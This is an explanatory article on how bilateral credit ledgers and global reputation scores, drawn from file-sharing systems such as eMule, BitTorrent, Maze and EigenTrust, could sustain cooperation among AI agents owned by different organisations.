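# Bilateral credit ledgers and global reputation for AI agents that help with one another's tasks

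## Why AI agents need a reason to help one another

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It plans, calls other software and can hand parts of the work to other agents. When one company runs all the agents, a coordinating agent assigns a subtask and another agent does it. An agent has no authority to assign work to agents with other owners, so they can decline its requests.

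Suppose that a software firm's agent has rewritten part of a billing program and asks a university laboratory's agent to review the code before it goes live. The laboratory's agent needs a search of case law that a law firm's agent could run, and the law firm's agent needs computing time, which the software firm has to spare. Each favour uses the helper's resources and delays its own work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists language-model usage, fees for outside services and energy among the costs of a delegated task. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes open markets for such exchanges, where agents bid for tasks, buy data and subcontract to one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that agents doing research for different organisations will need some way to compensate each other for resources.

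### The donation game

Game theorists call the simplest form of this situation the donation game. One party, the helper, chooses whether to give up an amount c so that another party, the receiver, gains a larger amount b. If the helper refuses, both get nothing. The receiver has no move, so any return of the favour has to come from outside the game. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), this is why the game became the standard benchmark for research on reputation.

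*Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) sets b at 7 and c at 1 in its simulations of file sharing. With the same numbers, the code review raises the software firm's payoff by 7 and lowers the laboratory's by 1. If the two never deal with each other again and nobody else learns of the refusal, an agent that acts in its owner's interest will refuse, and the pair loses a joint gain of 6.

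The same reasoning applies to all agents at once. Suppose 100 agents each make one request and receive one request per round, with partners drawn at random. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives the average payoffs. If i of the N agents help whoever asks and the rest always refuse, a helper earns b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a refuser earns bi/(N − 1). With b = 7 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

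| Helpers among 100 agents | Each helper earns | Each refuser earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | – | 6.00 |
| 99 | 5.93 | 7.00 | 5.94 |
| 50 | 2.46 | 3.54 | 3.00 |
| 10 | −0.36 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every mixed row, a refuser earns c + b/(N − 1) more than a helper, which is 1.07 here. (The second term arises because a helper cannot receive its own help.) Yet the average falls with each agent that stops helping. Nowak was describing natural selection, but the same arithmetic applies when owners copy whichever settings earn more. They copy refusal, and the average falls from 6 to 0, leaving every agent worse off than at the start.

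A free-rider is an agent that takes help and gives none, or gives far less than it takes. Many users of file-sharing networks were free-riders. *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) cites a measurement from 2000 in which about 70 per cent of Gnutella users offered no files, and a later one in which the figure was 85 per cent.

Developers can build agents that are disposed to help, and to some extent they already do. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden aims, but expect this to change once agents act for many different users and organisations. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that current language models refuse to cooperate in one-off games. They add that training or prompting for kindness works only as long as every user and every provider chooses to apply it. In a model that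 Feldman and Chuang describe, each user contributes if their generosity exceeds the burden of contributing, which grows as contributors become fewer. The network survives with some free-riders if generosity is above a certain level, and collapses if it is below.

### Returning help directly and indirectly

If goodwill is not enough, later help can be made to depend on earlier help. Feldman and Chuang distinguish two forms of this reciprocity by the evidence an agent uses. Under direct reciprocity, agent A decides how to treat B based only on what B has done for A. Under indirect reciprocity, A also considers how B has treated others.

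Each principle uses a different kind of record. A bilateral ledger is one agent's record of what it has given to and received from a particular partner, for use only between those two. The file-sharing program eMule keeps one. Such a ledger draws on private history, which is what an agent knows from its own exchanges alone. A global reputation is a score or record of an agent's conduct towards everyone, which any prospective partner can consult. It requires shared history, meaning pooled records of exchanges that are open to agents that took no part in them.

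The laboratory, the law firm and the software firm form a ring, the pattern Feldman and colleagues used to show how much depends on whether agents use private or shared history. Suppose all three agents keep only private history and help only those who have helped them. The laboratory's agent finds no record of past help from the software firm, so it refuses to review the firm's code. The law firm's agent refuses the laboratory for the same reason, and the software firm's agent refuses the law firm. None of the three favours happens, although each is worth a net 6 and all three agents were ready to do their part. With shared history, the laboratory's agent can see that the software firm lent computing time to the law firm, so it reviews the code. But the law firm may be lying about the loan, a risk that an agent avoids if it relies only on its own exchanges.

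Rings matter because requests between agents often run in one direction. For example, a legal-search agent may never need a code review. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as usually one-way and mutual delegation as a special case. Nowak points out that direct reciprocity requires repeated encounters between two parties who each have something to offer the other. He likens direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency.

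### What payment leaves unsolved

Software can also pay for help with money. *You Share, I Share* (Salek, Shayandeh and Kempe, 2011) sorts the incentive schemes of file-sharing networks into barter, reputation and currency. In 2005, Feldman and Chuang wrote that currency seemed highly impractical because there was no system for very small payments. Such systems now exist. The x402 standard, launched in May 2025, lets a program pay for a web request in cryptocurrency as it makes the request. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that x402 handled more than 100 million payments in its first seven months, worth $24 million in total.

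A price changes the donation game. If the software firm pays the laboratory 3 for the review, the firm gains 4 and the laboratory gains 2, so the laboratory does better by helping than by refusing. This holds only if the money and the work are exchanged at the same time. If the laboratory works first, the software firm can take the review and keep its 3. If the software firm pays first, the laboratory can keep the money whether or not it does the review, so it faces the same choice as in the original game, which is whether to give up 1 so that the software firm gains 7.

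*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), a survey with experiments, reports two payment failures deliberately induced in tests of x402. In the default configuration, both failures left the provider with completed work and no payment. With payment up front, both left the payer without the service, and a retry did not restore it. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show that the order of payment decides who bears the loss. Li and colleagues propose using protected hardware to make a payment final only if the requested program has run and its result has arrived. This would solve the problem for a database query, but it would help less with a code review, because a program can run exactly as specified and still miss the bug.

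How well payment works therefore depends on how easily someone can check the work. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an automatic check can replace trust for mathematical proofs and formally verified code, while open-ended research requires either a trustworthy supplier or expensive oversight. For work between these extremes, many markets use escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money until somebody approves the work. The buyer and seller then need to trust each other less and the evaluator more. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists ways to corrupt that evaluator, including bribery by the seller and one owner secretly running both seller and evaluator. The evaluator can also approve work too soon. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the seller post a bond and the buyer get a fixed period to dispute the result. Some errors surface only after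 that period, and for those they propose lowering the seller's reputation score, so their payment scheme also relies on a record of the seller's conduct.

Money has smaller drawbacks too. Transaction fees can make very small payments uneconomic, as Li and colleagues note of x402. Salek and colleagues observe that in a closed currency, a free opening balance encourages people to register repeatedly to collect it, while an empty one may keep newcomers away. If an agent can easily check work and tie payment to the check, it has little need for either a ledger or a reputation. In other cases, agents use payment alongside records of conduct, and those records still have to be reliable.

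### What is peculiar to AI agents

Much of the theory of reciprocity comes from biology and file sharing, but AI agents differ from animals and file-sharers in ways that affect the choice of scheme. An agent may have many partners and keep few of them. Li and colleagues describe agents that buy a service from a provider they have never dealt with, without an account or a contract. Coverage is the share of requests that come from someone about whom the helper has a record. Under these conditions, it can be very low if each agent counts only its own exchanges. It falls further when turnover is high, meaning that agents leave the population and new ones replace them at a high rate.

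New identities are also easy to create. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined ERC-8004, a public registry in which anyone can enter an agent on a blockchain and others can rate it. Between late January and mid-May 2026, it gained more than 170,000 identities on three blockchains. Only 3 to 15 per cent of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service address. On Ethereum, one transaction created as many as 182 identities, and the top 1 per cent of wallets held 58.5 per cent of the total. Some of this concentration arises because platforms register agents in bulk for their users. Still, the figures show that one owner can easily create many identities and present them as independent agents (Sybils), or drop an identity with a bad record and return under a new one (whitewashing). Gatta, Naviglio and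 Tarantelli (2026) conclude in *Tempting the Agent* that the fear of losing a good reputation restrains an agent only if regaining the lost business is slow or expensive.

It is also unclear what a record describes. An owner can copy an agent a thousand times, and each copy may start with an empty record even though it will behave exactly like the original. An owner can also put a different language model behind an established name. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a transferable token, so a good record can pass to a stranger with the token. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the identity that a registry records from the economic identity of whoever answers for the agent's conduct, and note that ERC-8004 supplies only the first.

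Finally, tasks differ in how much effort they take and how much they help. Feldman and colleagues assumed that every transaction places the same burden on all servers and brings the same benefit to all clients, which is a tolerable simplification for files. A code review, a search and an hour of computing time have no common unit, so a ledger needs a rule for how many searches offset one review. Reputation scores have the same problem. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and Xiong and colleagues found that the ratings in ERC-8004 measure such different things that nobody can compare them.

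### Criteria for judging a scheme

The first test of a scheme is whether it sustains help among agents that pursue their own owners' interests. Feldman and colleagues measure this by the average payoff per round, which in their game runs from 0, when everyone refuses, to 6, when everyone helps. Each agent must also do better by following the scheme than by ignoring it. Otherwise, owners will switch it off, and their agents will again face the incentives in the table above.

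A scheme must also treat newcomers fairly. A helper cannot tell an honest newcomer from a whitewasher, because both arrive with an empty record. The usual defence is to penalise all newcomers, which Feldman and Chuang describe as a burden on the whole system because it penalises honest agents too. A newcomer willing to help should be able to earn its standing without too much difficulty.

Besides whitewashing and fake identities, a scheme has to withstand collusion, false accusations, and agents that build up a good record in order to exploit it. Colluding parties may report help that nobody gave or trade favours only to raise their scores. No known scheme prevents all of this, so the practical test is whether cheating leaves the cheater worse off.

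Running either scheme also takes resources. An agent can keep a private history by itself, but Feldman and colleagues point out that a shared history requires either a central keeper or constant communication among the participants. Both schemes also require somebody to check whether the help was any good. If record-keeping and checking together use up more than b − c per favour, which is 6 in the example, they cancel the whole gain from helping.

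## Keeping a bilateral ledger

The file-sharing program eMule, which had millions of users by 2005, is a well-documented example of a bilateral ledger. Each user runs a copy of the program, called a client, which offers files to other clients and usually receives more requests than it can serve. The client puts these requests in a queue, where those from clients that have helped it before move up faster. The ledger therefore settles whom a client helps first. It does not settle whether the client helps at all, because users cannot switch uploading off completely, as aMule's *General FAQ* explains. (aMule is a version of eMule for several operating systems and has the same credit rule.)

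### Identifying the partner and recording the exchange

Every client has a permanent 128-bit number, its user hash, and other clients file their records of it under that number. The number is not secret, so an impostor could claim it and use up the owner's credit. To prevent this, each client creates a pair of cryptographic keys when it first starts: a private key for signing messages and a public key that others use to check the signatures.

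aMule's *Secure User Identification* sets out what happens each time two clients connect. Each sends the other a random number. The recipient combines that number with the sender's public key, signs the result with its own private key and sends the signature back. An eavesdropper cannot reuse an old signature, because the random number is new each time. A partner that fails the check can still ask for files, but it earns no credit and its score drops to the minimum. A client that loses its private key loses its credit with everyone. The keys are only 384 bits long, far too short by present standards, but the procedure would work equally well for agents with stronger ones.

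Each record takes up 119 bytes. According to aMule's *clients.met*, it contains the partner's user hash, the total data sent in each direction, the time of the last contact and the partner's public key. Kulbak and Bickson (2005), in *The eMule Protocol Specification*, stress that the client that received the help keeps the record that counts. If A has uploaded to B, A's credit is stored on B's computer, and B checks it when A asks B for a file. Anagnostakis, Harmantzis and colleagues (2006), in *On the Impact of Practical P2P Incentive Mechanisms on User Behavior*, point out that clients therefore have no reason to tamper with their own credit files. Nothing A writes in its own file changes its place in B's queue. Clients also need no extra messages to keep these records.

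### From the record to a place in the queue

The helper turns its record of a requester into a credit coefficient, C. Let U be the number of megabytes that the requester has given this helper, and D the number it has taken from this helper. Then

C = max(1, min(2U/D, √(U + 2), 10))

The term 2U/D compares giving with taking. A requester that has given as much as it has taken gets at most 2, and its coefficient falls if it goes on taking. On this term alone, a requester could reach 10 by giving five megabytes and taking one. The term √(U + 2) prevents that by limiting the coefficient according to the amount given, allowing only 2.6 for five megabytes and reaching 10 when U is 98. The cap of 10 limits the advantage any partner can gain. The floor of 1 protects debtors, so a client that has taken 1,000 megabytes and given none ranks level with one the helper has never dealt with.

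If U is below one megabyte, C is 1. Without this exception, a stranger who had given nothing would get √2, or about 1.4. If D is zero, 2U/D is undefined, and the program sets that term to 10. ScarAngel's *CreditSystems*, a guide to the credit rules in eMule's variants, gives 10 as the final coefficient in this case. However, Kulbak and Bickson's specification and the code in *eMule 49b. TK4 Mod 2.2b* also apply the square-root limit, so a client that has given 14 megabytes and taken nothing gets 4.

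The helper then scores each request by multiplying C by the seconds the request has waited and by a factor for the file, as aMule's *eD2k Network* describes. It serves the request with the highest score. If the files requested by a stranger and a partner have the same factor, the stranger outranks the partner only if it has waited more than C times as long.

| Given (U) | Taken (D) | 2U/D | √(U + 2) | C | Stranger's wait to match a partner's 1 hour | Time for the partner to catch a stranger with a 10-hour start |
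|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 4 hours | 3 h 20 min |
| 98 | 98 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 hours | 10 h |
| 98 | 7 | 28 | 10 | 10 | 10 hours | 1 h 7 min |
| 0 | 0 | set to 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 hour | never |

The last column matters because both clients' scores rise while they wait, and the partner's rises C times as fast. A stranger that arrives h hours before the partner stays ahead for only h/(C − 1) hours after the partner joins. A stranger that arrives at the same time or later has to wait until the partner has had its turn.

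The file factor can outweigh credit. It is 0.7 for a file of normal priority and 1.8 for one the helper has marked for release. A stranger asking for a release file therefore gains 1.8 points a second, while a partner with C = 2 asking for a normal file gains 1.4. A request with a higher score can also interrupt a download in progress. To avoid constant switching, the version that Kulbak and Bickson describe doubled a download's initial rating for its first 15 minutes. The shared community code that eMuleBB reviews still multiplies waiting time by credit and file priority.

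### BitTorrent's tit-for-tat

BitTorrent, another file-sharing system, also relies on exchanges between pairs, but its clients keep no lasting account of them. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, calls its method a variant of tit-for-tat, the strategy of helping a partner for as long as the partner helps you. Clients downloading the same file send each other the pieces they lack. Each uploads to a fixed number of others, four by default, and chooses them again every ten seconds, favouring those that have sent it data fastest on average over about the last 20 seconds. To find better partners, it also uploads to one client regardless of what that client has sent, and changes this choice every 30 seconds.

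Earlier versions used long-term totals, as eMule does. Cohen reports that they performed poorly because the value of bandwidth shifts rapidly as clients come and go. Current speed is a good guide when both sides want pieces of the same file and can repay each other immediately. But Capotă, Pouwelse and Epema note in *Decentralized credit mining in P2P systems* that rewarding current speed gives users no incentive to contribute beyond the transfer of a single file. Agents will seldom need each other's help at the same moment. If the laboratory's agent reviews code on Monday and needs computing time three weeks later, a 20-second average will no longer include the review.

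Clients can also game tit-for-tat on speed. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues, in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, found that above a certain upload speed a partner was almost certain to reciprocate, so any further speed was wasted. They built a client that chose its partners and upload speeds to get the most data back per unit sent. On live networks, it gave a user with 1 megabit per second of upload capacity a median performance gain of 70 per cent. When every client behaved this way, average performance could fall. eMule's coefficient, C, also stops rising with further giving once U is at least 98 and at least five times D, although giving more still builds up a reserve against later taking.

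### What credit does to waiting times

In *On the Impact of Incentives in eMule*, Carra, Michiardi and colleagues modelled an eMule client as a queue that is always full, so that a new request enters only when another leaves. This was realistic, because when they requested popular files from about 5,400 clients, more than 90 per cent had no room for another connection or request. They proved that the average times two groups spend in such a queue are inversely proportional to their coefficients, C. A request with C = 1 therefore waits, on average, ten times as long as one with C = 10, whatever the mix of requesters.

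Suppose that a share pⱼ of requests has coefficient Cⱼ, and let T₀ be the time that everyone would spend in the queue without credit. Their formula for the average time of group i then becomes

Tᵢ = T₀ / (Cᵢ × Σ pⱼ/Cⱼ)

With four equal groups, coefficients of 1, 2, 4 and 10, and T₀ = 1,000, the waiting times are 2,162, 1,081, 541 and 216. The average is still 1,000, so credit shifts waiting from partners to strangers without shortening the queue. The proportions were nearly the same in a simulation with six simultaneous uploads, where about a third of requesters left before their turn. There, the group with a coefficient of 1 waited 9.9 times as long as the group with a coefficient of 10.

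Carra and colleagues next ran a modified aMule client on the live network for about 12 days. Requests in the lowest class spent an average of 511 minutes in the system, compared with 49.5 minutes for those in the highest class. In another run, with one upload at a time instead of ten, the averages were 358 and 35 minutes. These averages exclude clients that gave up, so they probably understate the burden on the lowest class. That class accounted for 88 per cent of the downloads listed for the first run, because few requesters had earned much credit with this client.

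Some requests also wait much longer than the averages suggest. In simulations with eMule's rule, waiting times had a heavy tail. Carra and colleagues call these long waits starvation, which affects clients with few resources to offer. In their model, every request eventually succeeds because its score grows while it waits, but the wait can be long. aMule's *Slow Download Speeds* warns that a new client may wait days or even weeks for a file with very few sources. An agent with a deadline would have to look for help elsewhere.

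Their alternative adds credit to waiting time instead of multiplying the two. In the live test, each point of C counted as 14 minutes of waiting for a file of normal priority. This gave the best partners a 126-minute head start over strangers, and in theory their average waits should differ by the same amount. The lowest class waited an average of 366 minutes and the highest 245, a gap of about 120 minutes. The averages for two classes in between differed from the predictions by 32 and 65 minutes, but each class had only about a dozen downloads. In simulations, the heavy tail disappeared.

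A partner with the most credit therefore waited about a third less than a stranger, whereas under eMule's own rule it would have waited nine-tenths less. The additive rule puts newcomers at less of a disadvantage, but it does the same for free-riders, because the helper cannot tell the two apart. Carra and colleagues still prefer it because many eMule users are willing to contribute anyway. That argument is weaker for agents whose owners watch their costs. The bonus also has to suit the length of the queue, since a two-hour head start makes little difference if requests wait for a week but decides almost everything if they wait for an hour.

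### Adapting the rule to agents that can refuse

An agent that can refuse requests needs to do more than rank them. If the helper is idle, there is no queue, so it immediately serves even a free-rider with the minimum coefficient. Anagnostakis and colleagues also point out that an eMule client has no strong reason of its own to honour credit, and that some variants of the program ignore it. An agent's ledger therefore needs a balance that both sides can follow and a limit beyond which the helper refuses. A partner whose past help is not returned will then notice and can stop helping.

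The ratio in eMule's formula also measures loyalty poorly. In the table above, the client that has given 98 megabytes and taken 98 gets a coefficient of 2, while one that has given 14 and taken 2 gets 4. ScarAngel's guide lists several variants that rely more on the difference between the two totals. One variant, Lovelace, runs from 0.1 to 100 and gives almost 100 to the client with 98 each way. It also lets debtors fall below strangers, which gives them a reason to return under a new name. A plain running balance undervalues the partner with 98 each way, who stands at zero like a stranger. The simplest remedy is to store both totals and allow more debt to partners with a longer history of exchange.

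### Choosing a unit of credit

eMule can count megabytes because one megabyte takes about as much bandwidth to send as another. Vac made the same choice in a messaging specification, since deprecated, that counted every message as one unit. For agent work, the obvious counterpart is the token, the small piece of text by which providers charge for language models. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a currency backed by tokens, describes them as the unit in which the industry already prices and budgets agent work.

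However, tokens measure the resources the helper used and are a poor guide to how much the receiver benefited. An agent that uses 200,000 tokens to find a bug would earn four times as much credit as one that finds it with 50,000. Tokens from different models also differ in price, and the helper counts its own tokens. *Agent-OSI* (2026) proposes that a service declare its metering method in a manifest of its capabilities. Each quote includes a cryptographic reference to that declaration, so the service cannot change the method unnoticed after issuing the quote. The receiver must still check whether the count is correct. Computing time is a good unit when the favour is a loan of computing time, because the borrower can see how long the machine was available. For a code review, it would give a slower reviewer more credit for the same work.

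The two agents can instead agree on a price before the work starts. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes hypothetical personal assistants that bargain this way. One gives up something its user wants in return for compensation, then spends the compensation on a request that matters more to its user. A bilateral ledger allows the same trade as long as the later request goes to the same partner. An agreed price reflects rare skills and urgent deadlines, which a token count misses. But if the helper gets the full price for any review, it has no incentive to do a careful one.

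Credit can therefore depend on the outcome. A design document for MLDonkey, another client for the same network, describes how cheaters could earn credit by uploading random data, because the receiving program tested the data for corruption only much later. It is safer for agents to agree on the amount of credit and a test before the work starts, and to enter the credit only after running the test. This suits most tasks that have a usable test, such as writing a patch that must make a failing program run.

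Without such a test, the receiver has to judge the work and may undervalue it to save credit. The helper has its own copy of the record and can stop helping. The threat of stopping is often enough protection for small favours between regular partners. Hiring a third party to judge the work adds a fee and, as in escrow, the risk of a corrupt evaluator.

The choice of unit also affects which kinds of help agents offer. MLDonkey's designers complained that users who wanted credit shared popular files, while interesting but unpopular ones disappeared from the network. Anagnostakis and colleagues likewise found that some eMule users adjusted the number and type of files they shared to improve their places in queues. If every review earns the same credit, agents will prefer the easy ones, but two agents that bargain over each job can agree on more credit for the hard ones.

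### Why only two parties have to agree

Suppose the laboratory and the software firm value one code review at three hours of computing time. The software firm and the law firm value one legal search at two hours, and the law firm and the laboratory exchange one search for one review. If credit were transferable, a trader could exploit these inconsistent rates by turning two hours into a search, the search into a review and the review into three hours, gaining an hour each time. In bilateral ledgers, credit with the law firm cannot be used with the laboratory, so nobody can do this and each pair can set whatever rates suit it.

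*ClawCoin* argues instead for a single unit shared by all agents, so that they can compare quotes and settle a whole chain of subcontracts at once. A bilateral ledger lacks both advantages, but its users don't need a common currency or agreement among thousands of owners about what a review is worth.

If an agent uses eMule's formula to rank several partners, the unit it records help in can affect the ranking. The ratio 2U/D is the same in any unit, but √(U + 2) is not. A client that has given 14 megabytes has a square-root limit of 4. If the same gift were recorded as 14,000 kilobytes, the limit would be about 118, and the cap of 10 would apply instead. A helper that keeps one ledger in hours and another in reviews must therefore convert both into a single unit of its choosing before it ranks requests. It can do this privately, without its partners agreeing to the conversion rate.

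### Disputes, old credit and the limit on debt

The laboratory and the software firm keep the following ledger in hours of computing time. They have agreed that each review is worth 3 hours and that the debt limit is 6 hours.

| Event | Change | Laboratory owes |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm lends 4 hours | +4 | 4 |
| Laboratory's review passes the agreed test | −3 | 1 |
| Software firm lends 5 hours | +5 | 6 |
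| Laboratory asks for 2 more hours; software firm refuses | 0 | 6 |
| Laboratory's second review passes the test | −3 | 3 |

Each agent keeps its own copy of the ledger, and the copies can differ. *IPFS* (Benet, 2014) proposed a file system with an incentive scheme for exchanging blocks of data. According to *Bitswap* (davidjosearaujo), if two ledgers in that scheme do not match exactly when the partners connect, both start again from zero. This takes little work, but it lets a debtor clear its debt by presenting a false ledger, unless the creditor treats the mismatch as misconduct. Tribler, the file-sharing system that Capotă and colleagues worked on, has both parties sign a record of every transfer. If agents sign the balance after each job, they can disagree only about the latest job.

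They can also keep that job small. Interledger, a protocol for passing payments between systems, divides payments into very small packets so that a failure costs either side almost nothing. An agent could similarly review a program in ten parts and wait for credit after each. Larger jobs may justify a formal procedure for disputes. *Agent-OSI* calls for time limits, rules about admissible evidence and an arbitrator. *TessPay* (2026) has the working agent produce cryptographic evidence that it carried out the task. This helps when the dispute is about whether the work was done, but much less when it is about quality. If arbitration costs more than the favour was worth, the injured party does better to write off the loss and stop dealing with the other agent.

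Old credit eventually becomes a poor guide. In aMule, a partner's credit expires if the client has not seen the partner for 150 days, so a partner that keeps reconnecting keeps its credit indefinitely. For agents, the period should be longer than the usual gap between requests. If the laboratory needs computing time once a quarter, it will never be able to use credit that lapses after 60 days. If a unit's value changes quickly, the period should be shorter, or the partners should update the unit's price.

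Swarm, a network of computers that store and pass on data, gradually forgives debts instead. Each computer, or node, can use a little of its partners' capacity without ever repaying, which keeps small imbalances from blocking an otherwise useful connection. But if 100 partners each forgive one unit a day, a free-rider collects 100 units a day. *Altruism, reciprocity, and tokens to reward forwarding data* (2024) simulated several ways to cancel debt and found that the burden of tolerating free-riders was not negligible.

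The debt limit determines how much a helper can lose to one partner. It must be at least as large as the biggest job the partners want to exchange on credit, but it should be small enough that the debtor prefers staying to leaving without repaying. With the earlier figures of b = 7 and c = 1, an agent that owes 12 favours saves 12 by leaving, while each later exchange of favours is worth 6 to it. It gains by staying only if it expects more than two further exchanges, assuming it cannot get the same help elsewhere. A sensible limit therefore starts low and rises as the partnership lasts. Bitswap uses a softer limit, in which the probability of serving a debtor drops quickly once its debt ratio passes twice the established credit.

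In Swarm's *Bandwidth Incentives (SWAP)*, a debtor that reaches a hard limit can pay with a signed cheque in the network's currency or work off the debt by providing bandwidth. Working it off suits nodes that mainly pass on data for others, because their debts tend to cancel out. Swarm (2021) expects nodes that originate requests to run up debts too large to repay in service, so they must pay money or wait for the debt to shrink. An agent that often needs legal searches but has nothing the law firm wants is in the same position, however much it helps others, because the firm's ledger doesn't record that help.

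## Computing a global reputation

If the law firm's agent could see what another agent had done for others, it might run searches to help that agent even though that agent has nothing to offer the firm. For that, somebody has to combine many separate exchanges into one record that strangers can read. The record can be a running total, a score that depends on who gave each rating, or a label such as "good" or "bad".

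### Points totals

Maze, a file-sharing network run by a research team at Peking University, kept a points total for each of its 1.4 million registered users. Users earned points by uploading to anyone and spent them by downloading from anyone. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) gives the rules. Users started with 4,096 points and earned 1.5 for each megabyte they uploaded. When they downloaded a file, Maze deducted 1 point per megabyte for the first 100 megabytes, 0.7 for the next 300, 0.4 for the next 400 and 0.1 after that. For a 1,000-megabyte file, it therefore deducted 490 points from the downloader and gave the uploader 1,500.

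Points determined the order of service. Maze ranked waiting requests by

T = request time − 3 log₁₀ P

where P is the requester's points total and the lowest T goes first. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in points brings the same head start of three units of time. A user with 40,960 points overtakes a newcomer with 4,096 who asked up to three units earlier, and a user with 409,600 overtakes one who asked up to six units earlier. The rule resembles the additive one that Carra and colleagues tested on eMule, since credit does not multiply the time a request has waited. Maze also limited users with fewer than 512 points to 200 kilobits per second. Yang and Zhang, in *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, found these policies effective in general, although some selfish users responded by whitewashing.

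A points total lets the laboratory, the law firm and the software firm exchange favours in a ring, but all three must accept the same unit and the same rates.

The designers must also decide whether points should balance, so that one user's gain is another's loss. Lian, Peng and colleagues write in *Robust Incentives via Multi-level Tit-for-tat* that a balanced system is hard on users with slow connections or many unpopular files. It would also be hard on an agent with a rarely needed skill, which would have few chances to earn points. Maze's users voted for an unbalanced rule, under which uploading adds more points than downloading subtracts. However, this rule lets two colluding users create points by sending each other files.

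### EigenTrust

A points total gives a favour the same weight whoever reports it. EigenTrust, an algorithm for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to reports from agents with high scores. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it to steer users away from suppliers of fake or damaged files, and described it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They also suggested giving faster service to users with high scores. A helper could similarly use the scores to decide whose request to serve.

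After each exchange, the receiver rates the helper +1 or −1. Let sᵢⱼ be the sum of agent i's ratings of agent j. eBay simply added up everyone's ratings from the previous six months. EigenTrust first normalises them:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

Each agent thus has one unit of trust to divide among those that have served it well, so it cannot gain influence by giving very high ratings. If an agent has no positive ratings to give, its unit goes to the pre-trusted agents, a small group that the designers choose in advance, such as the network's founders.

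The algorithm then computes the scores in rounds. If tᵢ is agent i's score, the next round gives

tᵢ(new) = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + a × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is agent i's share of the pre-trust, and the shares add up to 1. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the total score that returns to the pre-trusted agents each round. The rest passes from each agent to those it trusts. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing.

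Computing a global reputation relies on transitive trust, which means trusting a stranger to some degree because someone you trust vouches for them. Kamvar and colleagues assume that agents that provide good files are also likely to rate others honestly. That is plausible when the main danger is deliberate sabotage, but a competent code reviewer may be a poor judge of legal searches.

Suppose a data broker's agent joins the agents of the laboratory, the law firm and the software firm. The table gives each agent's summed ratings of the others, followed by the normalised values. The broker has not rated anyone, so its whole unit of trust goes to the laboratory, the only pre-trusted agent.

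| Rater | Laboratory | Law firm | Software firm | Data broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | – | 3 → 0.75 | 1 → 0.25 | −2 → 0 |
| Law firm | 1 → 0.25 | – | 3 → 0.75 | 0 → 0 |
| Software firm | 2 → 0.50 | 1 → 0.25 | – | 1 → 0.25 |
| Data broker | none → 1 | none → 0 | none → 0 | – |

Let a be 0.2. Kamvar and colleagues start from the pre-trust shares, so the laboratory begins with a score of 1. In the first round, it passes on 0.8 of this, with 0.6 going to the law firm and 0.2 to the software firm. The remaining 0.2 returns to the laboratory as its pre-trust. In the second round, the laboratory receives 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.2) + 0.2 = 0.4.

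| Round | Laboratory | Law firm | Software firm | Data broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.400 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.424 | 0.320 | 0.176 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.290 | 0.277 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.397 | 0.294 | 0.253 | 0.055 |
| 6 | 0.405 | 0.289 | 0.256 | 0.051 |
| Final | 0.401 | 0.292 | 0.255 | 0.051 |

Simple addition would give the law firm and the software firm 4 points each, the laboratory 3 and the broker −1. EigenTrust ranks the law firm above the software firm because the law firm's best rating comes from the laboratory, which has the highest EigenTrust score.

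The formula turns negative sums into zeros, so the broker's score is the same as it would be if the laboratory had never dealt with it. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. A helper that wants to avoid agents with a history of bad work therefore needs a separate record of complaints.

The scores also depend on which agents are pre-trusted. If the software firm were pre-trusted, its score would rise from 0.255 to 0.455 and the laboratory's would fall from 0.401 to 0.227. The effect is smaller in larger networks, and in Kamvar and colleagues' simulations the pre-trusted users rarely had the highest scores. Still, competing companies could easily quarrel over who should be pre-trusted.

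EigenTrust scores always add up to 1, so they are only relative. A score of 0.05 is low among four agents but extremely high among 1,000, where the average is 0.001. A helper can therefore use the scores to rank requests, but they provide no natural threshold for refusing one.

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulated networks where up to 70 per cent of users supplied only fake files. When these users acted independently, about 10 per cent of all downloads were fake, compared with 5 per cent from honest mistakes alone. In a network of 20 honest users, if everyone always chose the supplier with the highest score, one user would eventually receive almost every request it could answer. Choosing suppliers with a probability proportional to their scores kept the busiest user's share to 8 per cent. If helping takes substantial resources, the first method would burden agents with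 good reputations.

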